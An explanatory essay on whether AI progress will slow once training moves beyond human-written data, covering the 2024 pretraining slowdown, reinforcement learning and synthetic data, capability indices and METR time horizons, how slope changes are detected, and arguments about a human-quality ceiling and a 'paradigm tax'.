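# Will AI progress slow when training moves beyond human-derived data?

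## What the forecast says and where it came from

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, got most of their knowledge from things people wrote. A model is trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code, and in the process it picks up much of what the writers knew. Since late 2024, a growing share of training has used a different method, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Some forecasters expect this change to affect the pace of progress. They argue that imitation carried models quickly towards human level because people had already worked out the ideas and written them down. They say further gains have to come from other kinds of training, and that progress may slow, as many observers thought it already had in 2024.

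The idea has no single traceable origin, but *On the future of language models* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023), an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum that December, states it clearly and early. The essay responds to a common argument that nothing is special about human ability, so an AI system that improves fast towards human level in some domain will probably carry on well past it. Cotton-Barratt replied that a language model gets its abilities by emulating people, so the argument does not straightforwardly apply, and progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance. On this view, it is a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 (OpenAI's models of 2019, 2020 and 2023) far into superhuman territory.

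The claim came with exceptions. Further training, or software that makes a model plan and revise its work, might push the model past human level, in which case the slow stretch could be short. And the limit applies only to what a model learned from its texts, such as knowledge of law, and not to how well the training process learns a language or generalises a pattern, which the process did not copy from anyone.

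A second essay from about the same time, *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, reached a similar conclusion ("foom" is slang for a runaway increase in machine intelligence). It argued that a very large model trained on very large amounts of human text would simulate human writing extremely well, but not the writing of anyone cleverer than a human. Progress beyond that point, it argued, would be inherently slow because each further gain would require disproportionately more resources.

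Two objections in the comments below the essay have held up. One reader pointed out that the text a model predicts depends on the world as well as on the people who wrote it, so a model might need to understand physics better than a physicist does to predict the results section of that physicist's paper very accurately. Another noted that checking a mathematical proof is much easier than writing one, so a model that can find proofs can make its own training data. The essay's author granted that narrow superhuman skill is much easier to achieve, but assumed that a model that is smarter in general needs roughly as much new data as its original training set contained. The author conceded that the argument would fail if a set of narrow skills turned out to be enough.

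### How the training works, and what people put into it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. A small adjustment to its weights, the model's internal numbers, then makes the true next token slightly more likely. Trillions of these steps produce a base model. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that everything after pretraining mostly harnesses the intelligence that pretraining creates. People wrote nearly all the text used at this stage, but hardly any of them wrote it for a model, which is a large part of why it was so cheap.

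Fine-tuning on human examples is also imitation, but of more skilled people. They write out good answers, or record themselves doing a job, and the model trains on those. Their work has become expensive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and that data companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed specialists. The natural limit for a model that copies a banker's spreadsheets is the banker's skill.

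Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, so nobody has to show it how to solve a problem. In a programming exercise with automatic tests, for example, the model writes many solutions and the tests run on each. Training then makes the steps that led to a pass more likely and the steps that led to a failure less likely. The test result is a verifiable reward, meaning a score that a program can compute reliably. A checked proof or a correct numerical answer works equally well. By rewarding correct final answers in this way, companies produced reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they reply.

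In principle, progress is then limited by the difficulty of the exercises and the reliability of the checker, and no longer by the skill of a human teacher. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, gave the standard precedent in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing huge numbers of games against itself and went straight past human level, which was possible because Go has an objective measure of good play. It was also a very narrow system, and Ord guessed that language models are thousands of times more general.

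Synthetic data is training material that an AI system wrote. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in mathematics, a model can produce a large supply of problems with answers and keep only the ones that check out, which then become training data for its successor. Companies also routinely use the output of their largest models to train smaller, cheaper ones. The method is much weaker when there is no way to check the output, because anything false the model has learned will carry over into the training data. Forethought notes that, with current techniques, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human material.

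"Beyond human data" is a matter of degree. A model has already been trained on human text when it starts RL, and its first successful attempts at a problem draw on what it learned from that text. Most of the tasks it practices on also come from people. An RL environment is a practice setting with tasks and a scoring rule, and companies build many of the harder ones from real software. The startup Mechanize, for example, turns complex existing systems into tasks. In a typical design, the AI must reproduce a program that human engineers wrote, and its version is tested against the original.

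Specialists are scarce here as well. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. He told the publication Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system). That work requires expert attackers, and the number available to hire is limited. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

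This dependence differs from that of pretraining because a human-built environment may supply only the question and the marking scheme, while human text supplies the answers. A model trained in such an environment can therefore return a better answer than any its builders could have written, and Forethought thinks this already happens. How far training has moved beyond human data depends on whether people provided the solution, only the problem, or only the rules of the game. Most RL for language models is somewhere in the middle, and it is wrong to forecast as if the change were a switch from one kind of data to another.

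### The stall of 2024

People were already warning in June 2024 that AI progress would slow when human data ran out. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu's warning that companies short of text could no longer scale up their models efficiently. The journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that the next generation of models would be a smaller step than GPT-4 had been, citing a shortage of good training data among other reasons.

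In The Obsolete Newsletter, Lovely collected reports from November 2024 that scaling was yielding smaller gains. The Information, a technology publication, had learned from OpenAI employees that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. High-quality data was running out, and the synthetic data OpenAI added made Orion resemble its older models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known believer in scale, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Lovely cautioned that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals, so it would benefit if scale mattered less. Within days, *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (Chapman and Pigman, 2024) described a quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley that the breakthroughs might be slowing down.

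Sutskever made the point at the NeurIPS research conference that December, saying that there is only one internet. Computers keep getting faster, but the stock of human text does not grow to match. The Decoder summarised the talk as saying that the pretraining era was reaching its natural limits, but Sutskever did not predict a halt. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* describes an analogy from the same talk, in which human ancestors departed from the ratio of brain to body mass that other mammals follow. AI might likewise find something new to scale.

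OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the gloomy reports. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first convincing results from the underlying work to mid-2023, in an internal project called RLSlow. Some people connected the reports with the new kind of model at the time. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) quoted Lebrecht, of the Allen Institute for AI, who saw "saturated performance" in pretraining and plenty of room for improvement in the training that follows it. OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025 and said that it had put ten times more computation into RL and still found clear gains, much as it once had with pretraining (OpenAI, 2025).

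OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and it made little impression. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it had used about ten times the computation of GPT-4, but that OpenAI released it with almost no fanfare and soon announced its retirement. He concluded that there had been "a kink in the curve" between the two models, though he admitted that the curve is hard to measure and that others disagreed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, says that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and only another tenfold for GPT-4.5.

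All of this is now out of date. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. Even pretraining has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than over the previous four years.

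Some people said in 2024 that returns to pretraining had weakened, and they had decent evidence. Those who inferred that AI as a whole would slow were wrong, because a second method was ready when pretraining faltered. Forethought argues that the shortage of good text still made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, and that new techniques such as RL made up the difference. That is a reasonable reading, though nobody can observe how AI would have progressed with more text. One successful switch to a new method also doesn't guarantee another. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* compares the situation to hybrid and electric cars reaching the market as improvements to combustion engines tailed off, but still says the change made the future rate of progress harder to predict.

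### Three forecasts under one name

People who expect a slowdown "beyond human data" often mean different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

In the oldest version of the forecast, progress slows when the supply of human text runs short. This is what Besiroglu and Sutskever had in mind. It doesn't depend on models reaching human level, since a shortage could slow progress while they were still mediocre. In a broader version, the missing material is a record of how people do their jobs, much of which nobody ever wrote down. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, made this case to Transformer. He suspects that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the working day, the recording would take months and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He also suspects that enough delays of this sort would lengthen a rapid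 AI takeoff by several years.

Another version of the forecast says that progress will slow when the early gains from RL are used up. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training computation on RL. It can increase that a hundredfold by moving chips from other training, but after that RL can grow only as fast as the company's total computation. According to TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst*, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that gains in reasoning models would slow within a year as growth in computation fell back to about fourfold annually. The essay *A Bear Case* predicts a slowdown for a different reason. It says that RL on language models will not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to check, and that elsewhere it will bring a "fixed-size improvement" and then little more. On either account, RL has given models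 a temporary boost, and progress after it will be slower but not necessarily slow by older standards.

In the version closest to Cotton-Barratt's, progress slows when models surpass the quality of the best human data, a level Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. A lab with unlimited text of ordinary human quality would have no shortage in Besiroglu's sense, but it would still run out of examples better than its own model's work. Someone, or more likely an AI system, would then have to create better material. Forethought expects a fairly minor, one-time slowdown. For instance, each step might take 50% longer, but if each step was already going to be quicker than the last, it still would be. Forethought's essay is about a period in which AI systems do most AI research and improve rapidly as a result, and its author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of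 that period.

Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that AI progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems are improving themselves. He expects capability jumps over the next few years to be at least as large as those since 2023.

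## How a change of training method would show up in a capability curve

Each of these forecasts is a claim about the slope of a curve that plots some measure of AI ability against time. The simplest change of slope is a kink, where the curve runs straight at one slope until a certain date and straight at another slope afterwards. If y is the measure, t is time and t0 is the date of the break, then:

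y = a + b·t before t0

y = a + b·t + c·(t − t0) after t0

Here a is the starting level, b is the old slope and c is the change in slope, so the new slope is b + c. In a slowdown, c is negative. The two pieces meet at t0, so a slowdown is not visible at the break itself. The shortfall starts at zero and grows with time.

In a jump, the level shifts by a fixed amount d at time t0 and the slope stays the same, so y = a + b·t + d after t0. If a measure that rises 14 points a year jumps by 7, AI moves half a year ahead of the old schedule and stays there. A jump is easy to mistake for a kink because, when spread over several model releases, it looks like an acceleration while it lasts, and the return to the old pace then looks like a slowdown.

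The slope can also change gradually, with no single date. Epoch AI has acknowledged that its method of detecting accelerations assumes one breakpoint, and that real accelerations may be more continuous. A change of training method seems more likely to produce a gradual change than an abrupt one, since companies shifted computation towards RL over several generations of models.

### Two measures that cover several years

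Most AI tests are useful for only a short time. Early models score near zero, and a few generations later the best ones score near 100%, after which the test can't tell a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many such tests into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is:

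score = σ(α·(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number to a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and α values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The fit doesn't use release dates or computation, so it didn't assume the roughly straight rise in capability over time that they found.

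The public version of Epoch AI's capability index draws on 41 benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum. Each new batch of results changes the whole fit, so an old model's score can shift without anyone retesting it. A slight bend in the curve could appear or disappear for the same reason.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures something easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from choices that take a second to projects that take 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and had AI agents attempt each task about eight times. For each AI they then fitted:

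chance of success = σ(β·(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how sharply success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the AI's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an AI can run unattended. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

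By 2026 the best models had exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. No task takes over 30 hours, and since May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates near the top of the range also depend more on the analyst's choices. In a research note, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. When the analyst altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the extra successes made the fitted curve steeper.

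With a doubling every four months, a 35% error is worth about two and a half months of progress. That is a serious error when judging a single model, but it matters less for the trend. As Kwa and colleagues point out, the errors are strongly correlated, so a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI makes every model look more capable. This correlation limits the error in the slope only while the newest models are well within the range of the tasks.

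In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

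### The same progress on different axes

A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, while the same data curve sharply upward on an ordinary one. A test capped at 100% instead makes steady progress appear to slow as scores near the cap. Suppose capability rises by one unit with each generation, and α is 1. Under the ECI formula, the scores of seven successive models might be 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%. The gain per generation falls from a peak of 23 points to 3.

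The time horizon can also make steady progress look uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steadily improving models could therefore move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down.

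Some critics go further and argue that general AI capability has no natural y-axis. To say that progress has slowed, one needs a scale on which every unit is the same amount of ability, much as every degree Celsius is the same amount of temperature. The ECI's spacing depends on an assumed S-shaped function, σ, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% equal to a rise from 73% to 88% when both happen on tests of the same steepness. Another function might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Epoch AI maintains that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but no benchmark result could confirm that. Hours are not a natural unit either. If they were, the update from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, to Opus 4.6, which had one of twelve, would have added more ability than the entire previous history of AI.

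The critics also worry that the choice of tests could make steady progress look like a speed-up. People design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived in 2024 along with the reasoning models that are good at such things. Steady progress could look faster if these tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did. METR's tasks have a similar break between very short software actions and longer projects, so agreement between the two measures might reflect a shared flaw.

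Smoothly relabelling an axis can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. It also preserves the ratio of the slopes immediately on either side of the corner, so a slope that suddenly halves on one scale will suddenly halve on any smooth relabelling of it. The y-axis argument is therefore much stronger against gradual bends than against kinks. However, a kink and a quick bend look alike in noisy data, and a scale may not be smooth where two sets of tests are joined.

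The scales also agree more closely than one might expect from the argument. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability in odds of success instead of human hours, and after rescaling got almost the same graph as METR's. So measuring in hours does not fully explain the straight line, though the line still describes success only on METR's software tasks.

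A third reply is to measure how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, which avoids the y-axis. Two models that are equal on one scale stay equal however that scale is relabelled, and computation has a natural unit. In practice, there are too few data for a precise estimate. When Ho and colleagues looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation, their estimates of the annual reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

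The critics are right that no single chart can establish that AI in general is improving half as fast as before. A chart can support the narrower claim that a particular measure changed slope around a certain date, and that claim is more convincing if measures built from different tests changed at around the same time.

### Time, computation and research effort

Even a perfect y-axis would leave a question about the x-axis. The forecasts are about what labs get for their effort, while most charts show what happens per year. Ho and colleagues connect the two with a simple equation:

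C = k·log F + b

Progress per year is k times the yearly growth in log F, plus the yearly growth in b, where F is the computation used in training, k is the return on it, and b is the quality of the methods. The central estimates, on the original scale, are 0.168 for k and about 0.30 a year for the growth in b. If computation grows fourfold a year, it contributes about 0.23, for a total of 0.53, close to the measured 0.55 a year.

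Suppose that models run out of human examples better than their own work, and k halves. Progress falls to about 0.41 a year. But if the labs respond by increasing computation sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, progress returns to 0.53, and the chart against time shows no slowdown. It is just as easy to mistake slower growth in computation for a decline in how well training works. If k stays the same but computation grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the curve bends downward by the same amount as in the first case.

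k is not known well enough for a plot of capability against computation to settle the question. Ho and colleagues had enough data from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The computation needed for a given capability fell by anywhere from nothing to 50-fold a year, depending on the family. They also had too little data to test whether k changes, as some slowdown forecasts predict it will, so they assumed that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged.

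AI help with research makes a change of training method harder to see in a capability curve. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort and leads to better models. If AI doubles effective research effort just as each unit of effort starts to yield half as much, the curve against time stays straight.

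Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is doing research. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts the speed-up but doubts that explanation must attribute more of it to another part of the loop, such as research effort yielding more than it used to. Even people with inside access can't easily tell which explanation is right, because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

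Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated only if it is twice as fast as before and AI plausibly caused the increase, as opposed to growth in computation or other inputs. A forecast of slowdown also needs a test that separates the effect of the training method from growth in inputs, because returns may have fallen even if the capability curve stays straight over time.

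### How long a break stays hidden

In this invented example, a capability index rises 14 points a year for two years, with a new best model every three months, and then slows to 7 points a year. Each model's score has a random measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about a third of the scores are off by more than 3 points.

The first model after the break is on average only 1.75 points below the old trend, well within the error. Even after six months, the average shortfall is 3.5 points. To make the problem easier, suppose an analyst knows the date of the break and fits the two-segment line. Following the usual standard in science, the analyst reports a slowdown only if the estimated drop in slope is at least about twice its standard error (the typical error in the estimate).

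| Time since the break | Average shortfall from the old trend | Standard error of the change in slope | Chance of detecting the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 points | 7.7 points a year | 15% |
| 12 months | 7 points | 4.1 points a year | 40% |
| 18 months | 10.5 points | 2.9 points a year | 67% |
| 24 months | 14 points | 2.4 points a year | 84% |

The chance of detecting the slowdown reaches one half after about 15 months, when AI is already more than half a year behind the old schedule. A milder slowdown takes longer to detect. In Forethought's illustration, each step takes 50% longer, which would cut the curve's slope by a third. The chance of detecting that change would be only about one half after two years.

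Nobody knows the date of the break in advance, and analysts tend to choose one after looking at the chart. Suppose the slope stayed at 14 points a year, but one model scored 3 points too high and another, a year later, 3 points too low. A line between them rises only 8 points, so it looks as if progress has nearly halved. People readily notice such pairs because a lucky score looks like the end of a fast period. Using a computer to fit every possible date and keep the best has the same weakness. With two segments and 17 models, the search raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to roughly 15%, even when the errors are completely random.

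Ho and colleagues ran a larger exercise of this kind with simulated accelerations. Their software detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months under moderate noise, far sooner than in the example above, but it used data on dozens of models a year and a looser standard. It also chose the break date from the data, and on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend it as a way to flag possible changes for further investigation, which seems right. An analyst who picks the date beforehand, such as the release date of the first reasoning model, has a much stronger case than one who finds it afterwards.

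Release decisions can also mislead readers of these charts, which show only models that someone has tested. If a company holds back its best model for six months, the curve flattens and then jumps, with no change in the underlying research.

### What each forecast would look like

If human text is running short, the effect should appear first in pretraining. Added computation should reduce the pretraining loss by less than earlier experience predicts, regardless of how capable the models are. The overall capability curve might not bend, because RL could make up the difference. If the missing data is instead a record of how people do their jobs, coding and mathematics would keep improving at the same rate while work that people seldom write down fell behind.

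If the early gains from RL run out as forecast, the capability curve should bend twice. It would steepen when labs begin moving computation into RL, then return to roughly its old slope, at a higher level, when they have little left to move. The second bend might not appear in a plot of capability against the logarithm of RL computation, because it comes from slower growth in that computation. *A Bear Case* describes a "fixed-size improvement", which would appear as a jump, mostly on work that a program can check.

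METR's new tasks partly test that last point. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. But one round of poor results doesn't show how fast models are improving. Researchers will need to test several generations of models on the same tasks to find out whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or just started from a lower level.

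If the obstacle is the human-quality ceiling, the curve should bend at a certain level of ability rather than on a certain date. The curve for programming might bend in one year and the curve for legal work in another, as models overtake the best people in each field. A lab a year behind the leaders should meet the same bend a year later, unless it has been training on the leaders' output. Progress per unit of computation and research effort should fall, even if progress per year doesn't. This forecast is also the hardest of the forecasts to test with existing measures. METR measures the length of a task by timing people who complete it, but researchers have to estimate the length when nobody succeeds, as would happen with tasks beyond the best human experts.

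## Why progress might slow above the level of human data

Returns to pretraining diminish long before any question of human level arises, because each cut in the pretraining loss takes more computation than the last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula for the lowest loss L that C arithmetic operations can achieve:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

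No model can get the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. The rest of the loss shrinks by about 30% with every tenfold increase in computation. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 operations cuts the loss by 0.26, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 cuts it by only 0.04.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading lab, whose spending grows exponentially, with someone with a fixed training budget of $1,000. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both. By the paper's estimates, the lab's lead widens for a little over three years, then narrows as both models approach the floor of 1.7. They suggest this happens because predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities, and the ones left for larger models to learn are rarer and narrower.

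This is a good reason to expect less from pretraining alone, but not to expect progress to slow at human level in particular. The 30% cut is the same at every scale, including from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Progress would slow there only if ability depended on the absolute size of the cut, and even small cuts can matter a great deal in long tasks. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 13% to 37%.

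The argument also assumes a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it holds for models that learn from RL or synthetic data, since those methods change both what a model learns and how well it learns it. That uncertainty now applies to much of the field. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the later stages of training have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

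### Predicting text and writing it

The floor in the formula is the loss of a perfect predictor, which would have to be far more capable than the people whose text it predicted. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page could easily pick the primes and multiply them, but a model sees the product first and must factor it to predict the next numbers, which is extremely hard for large primes.

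*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s. A model learning to predict each entry would do better if it worked out the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never did.

People are not especially good at predicting the next token. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes experiments in which people and models guessed the next token of ordinary web text. The people did consistently worse than even GPT-2-large, which is tiny by current standards. So language models passed human level at their own training task years ago, and pretraining kept improving them after that.

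Readers commenting on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out a gap in this reply. The reply shows that training keeps rewarding ability above human level, but a real model may never acquire that ability. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes the point and mentions models that were trained on orbital paths but failed to apply Newton's mechanics. One possible reason comes from the loss formula. Very little of the internet depends on factoring large numbers, so learning to do it would barely reduce the average loss, and a model would probably learn it late, if at all.

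A good predictor of human text also reproduces human mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows her character well enough to act out the character's errors, though she is less error-prone herself. A model could therefore be more capable than its answers show, and it may take another kind of training to bring out that ability.

Even a model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and it played at about 1500. To reach that level, the model has to choose its most likely move nearly every time, instead of varying its moves as much as the players did. This amounts to a majority vote among the players, in which one person's blunder gets few votes. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players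 rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in the games.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made different mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their combined writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model can also learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, or combine two facts when no single expert knew both.

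All of these gains still depend on the pieces of the answer being somewhere in the human data. Voting doesn't help when the best people share a mistake, or when nobody has found the answer. The limit of imitation is therefore somewhat above the best individual, but nobody knows by how much.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought's argument is about the quality of training data, and would apply even if the loss formula didn't. Forethought defines the human-quality ceiling only loosely. An expert's recorded demonstration of how to design a machine-learning experiment is roughly at the ceiling, a good undergraduate's is below it, and a superintelligence's would be above it.

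Below the level of human data, developers improve their training data by using better human work that already exists. They filter out bad web pages, pay better experts and turn better software into exercises. None of these methods works above that level, where someone has to create the better material. An AI system might have to think for a long time to produce a demonstration better than anything in its training data. It would also have to design exercises that teach models to write better software than anyone has written.

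Forecasts of rapid self-improvement usually extrapolate the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Forethought thinks that much of this apparent progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, part of the trend depends on a supply of better human data that runs out once AI reaches the level of that data, and the forecasts overestimate how fast AI will improve. The quality of the methods, b in the equation from Ho and colleagues, would grow more slowly.

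This makes sense, but there is already some evidence that the effect is small. In many fields data quality has been approaching the ceiling for years, as companies moved from casual workers to bankers and other specialists. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, the ceiling can't matter very much. But labs also put far more computation into RL over the same period, which could have hidden a modest slowdown.

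The ceiling could instead speed up progress. In a footnote, Forethought considers whether improving data might become gradually harder as it nears the ceiling. Past progress would then already include a small slowdown each year. Those slowdowns would stop once AI had passed the ceiling, and progress would accelerate more than the old trend implied. Forethought thinks a sudden change is more likely, because extracting data and constructing it are such different activities. Nobody has measured whether the change is gradual or sudden, and the answer determines whether the ceiling slows progress or speeds it up.

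### Where better data could come from

The main reason to expect progress above the level of human data is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so experts can set problems they could not solve themselves. Forethought expects data to keep improving for this reason, and argues only that improving it will be harder.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the subject. Hard calculations can remain easier to check however good the solver becomes. For plain facts, the advantage tends to be temporary. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it, and in most cases the gap closed with further training. In matters of taste, a model may prefer work that is better than its own, but nobody can score the result objectively.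 Much of the judgment in research seems closer to taste than to calculation.

Models can improve somewhat without an outside checker. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write 128 answers to each problem, grade those answers themselves and keep the ones they graded highest. If 60% of all the answers are right but 70% of the kept ones are, the model has gained 10 points by checking. The researchers also divided the gain by the room left for improvement, which in this example gives 10 out of 40, or 25%. The smallest models gained nothing, but on mathematics problems the relative gain grew with pretraining computation under some methods of grading.

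Training on the selected answers helped for only a few rounds. After that, checking the answers brought no further improvement, and larger models reached this limit about as quickly as smaller ones. The answers also became less varied. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and graded their own answers, and a reliable outside checker should do better. The experiments suggest that a model can't improve indefinitely by grading its own answers, though a more heavily pretrained model can gain more from doing so.

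Developers can also get training data by letting a model think for longer. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems when it answers quickly and 40% when it works for an hour. Its developers train it on the successful hour-long attempts, and it then solves 20% when answering quickly. With an hour, it may now solve 55%, which gives the developers better examples for the next round. This is the basic idea of iterated distillation and amplification, and AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way.

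Genewein and colleagues discuss this method in reply to the "data wall", the first obstacle they list between human-level AI and superintelligence. They think models could produce training data just beyond their own abilities by thinking for longer, and could get more data from simulations and RL. They therefore think a shortage of data might be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". But they also say that today's models stop benefiting from extra thinking time fairly soon, and that repeated training on self-generated data often plateaus or makes the model worse.

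Progress above the human ceiling also takes more resources, even though longer thinking makes it possible. A human expert can write a better demonstration than a weaker model can without thinking for unusually long, but above the ceiling the best available author is the AI itself, which has to use scarce computation to exceed its ordinary standard.

### The paradigm tax

Forethought's other reason for a slowdown applies to AI systems that do AI research. The essay considers the point it calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. At that point, the AI systems would be faster, more numerous and better informed than people, but would probably still need far more data to learn something new. Current language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over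 a lifetime.

AI systems trained on human data would owe much of their skill to the large amount people have written about existing techniques. A model learns about the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from the original paper and from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and code repositories. If AI systems invent a replacement for the Transformer, nobody will have written any of this about the replacement. The same would be true of a new programming language, and a new way of organising research would make existing practice environments less useful. AI could therefore be worse than people at using the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on the techniques it inherited. Forethought calls the extra effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

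The inventor could add a write-up of the new technique to the next model's training data. Forethought replies that a few papers won't replace millions of varied examples while AI still learns so inefficiently. AI systems could generate the examples, but at extra expense. Companies could instead avoid techniques that are too expensive to teach, but they would miss promising ideas.

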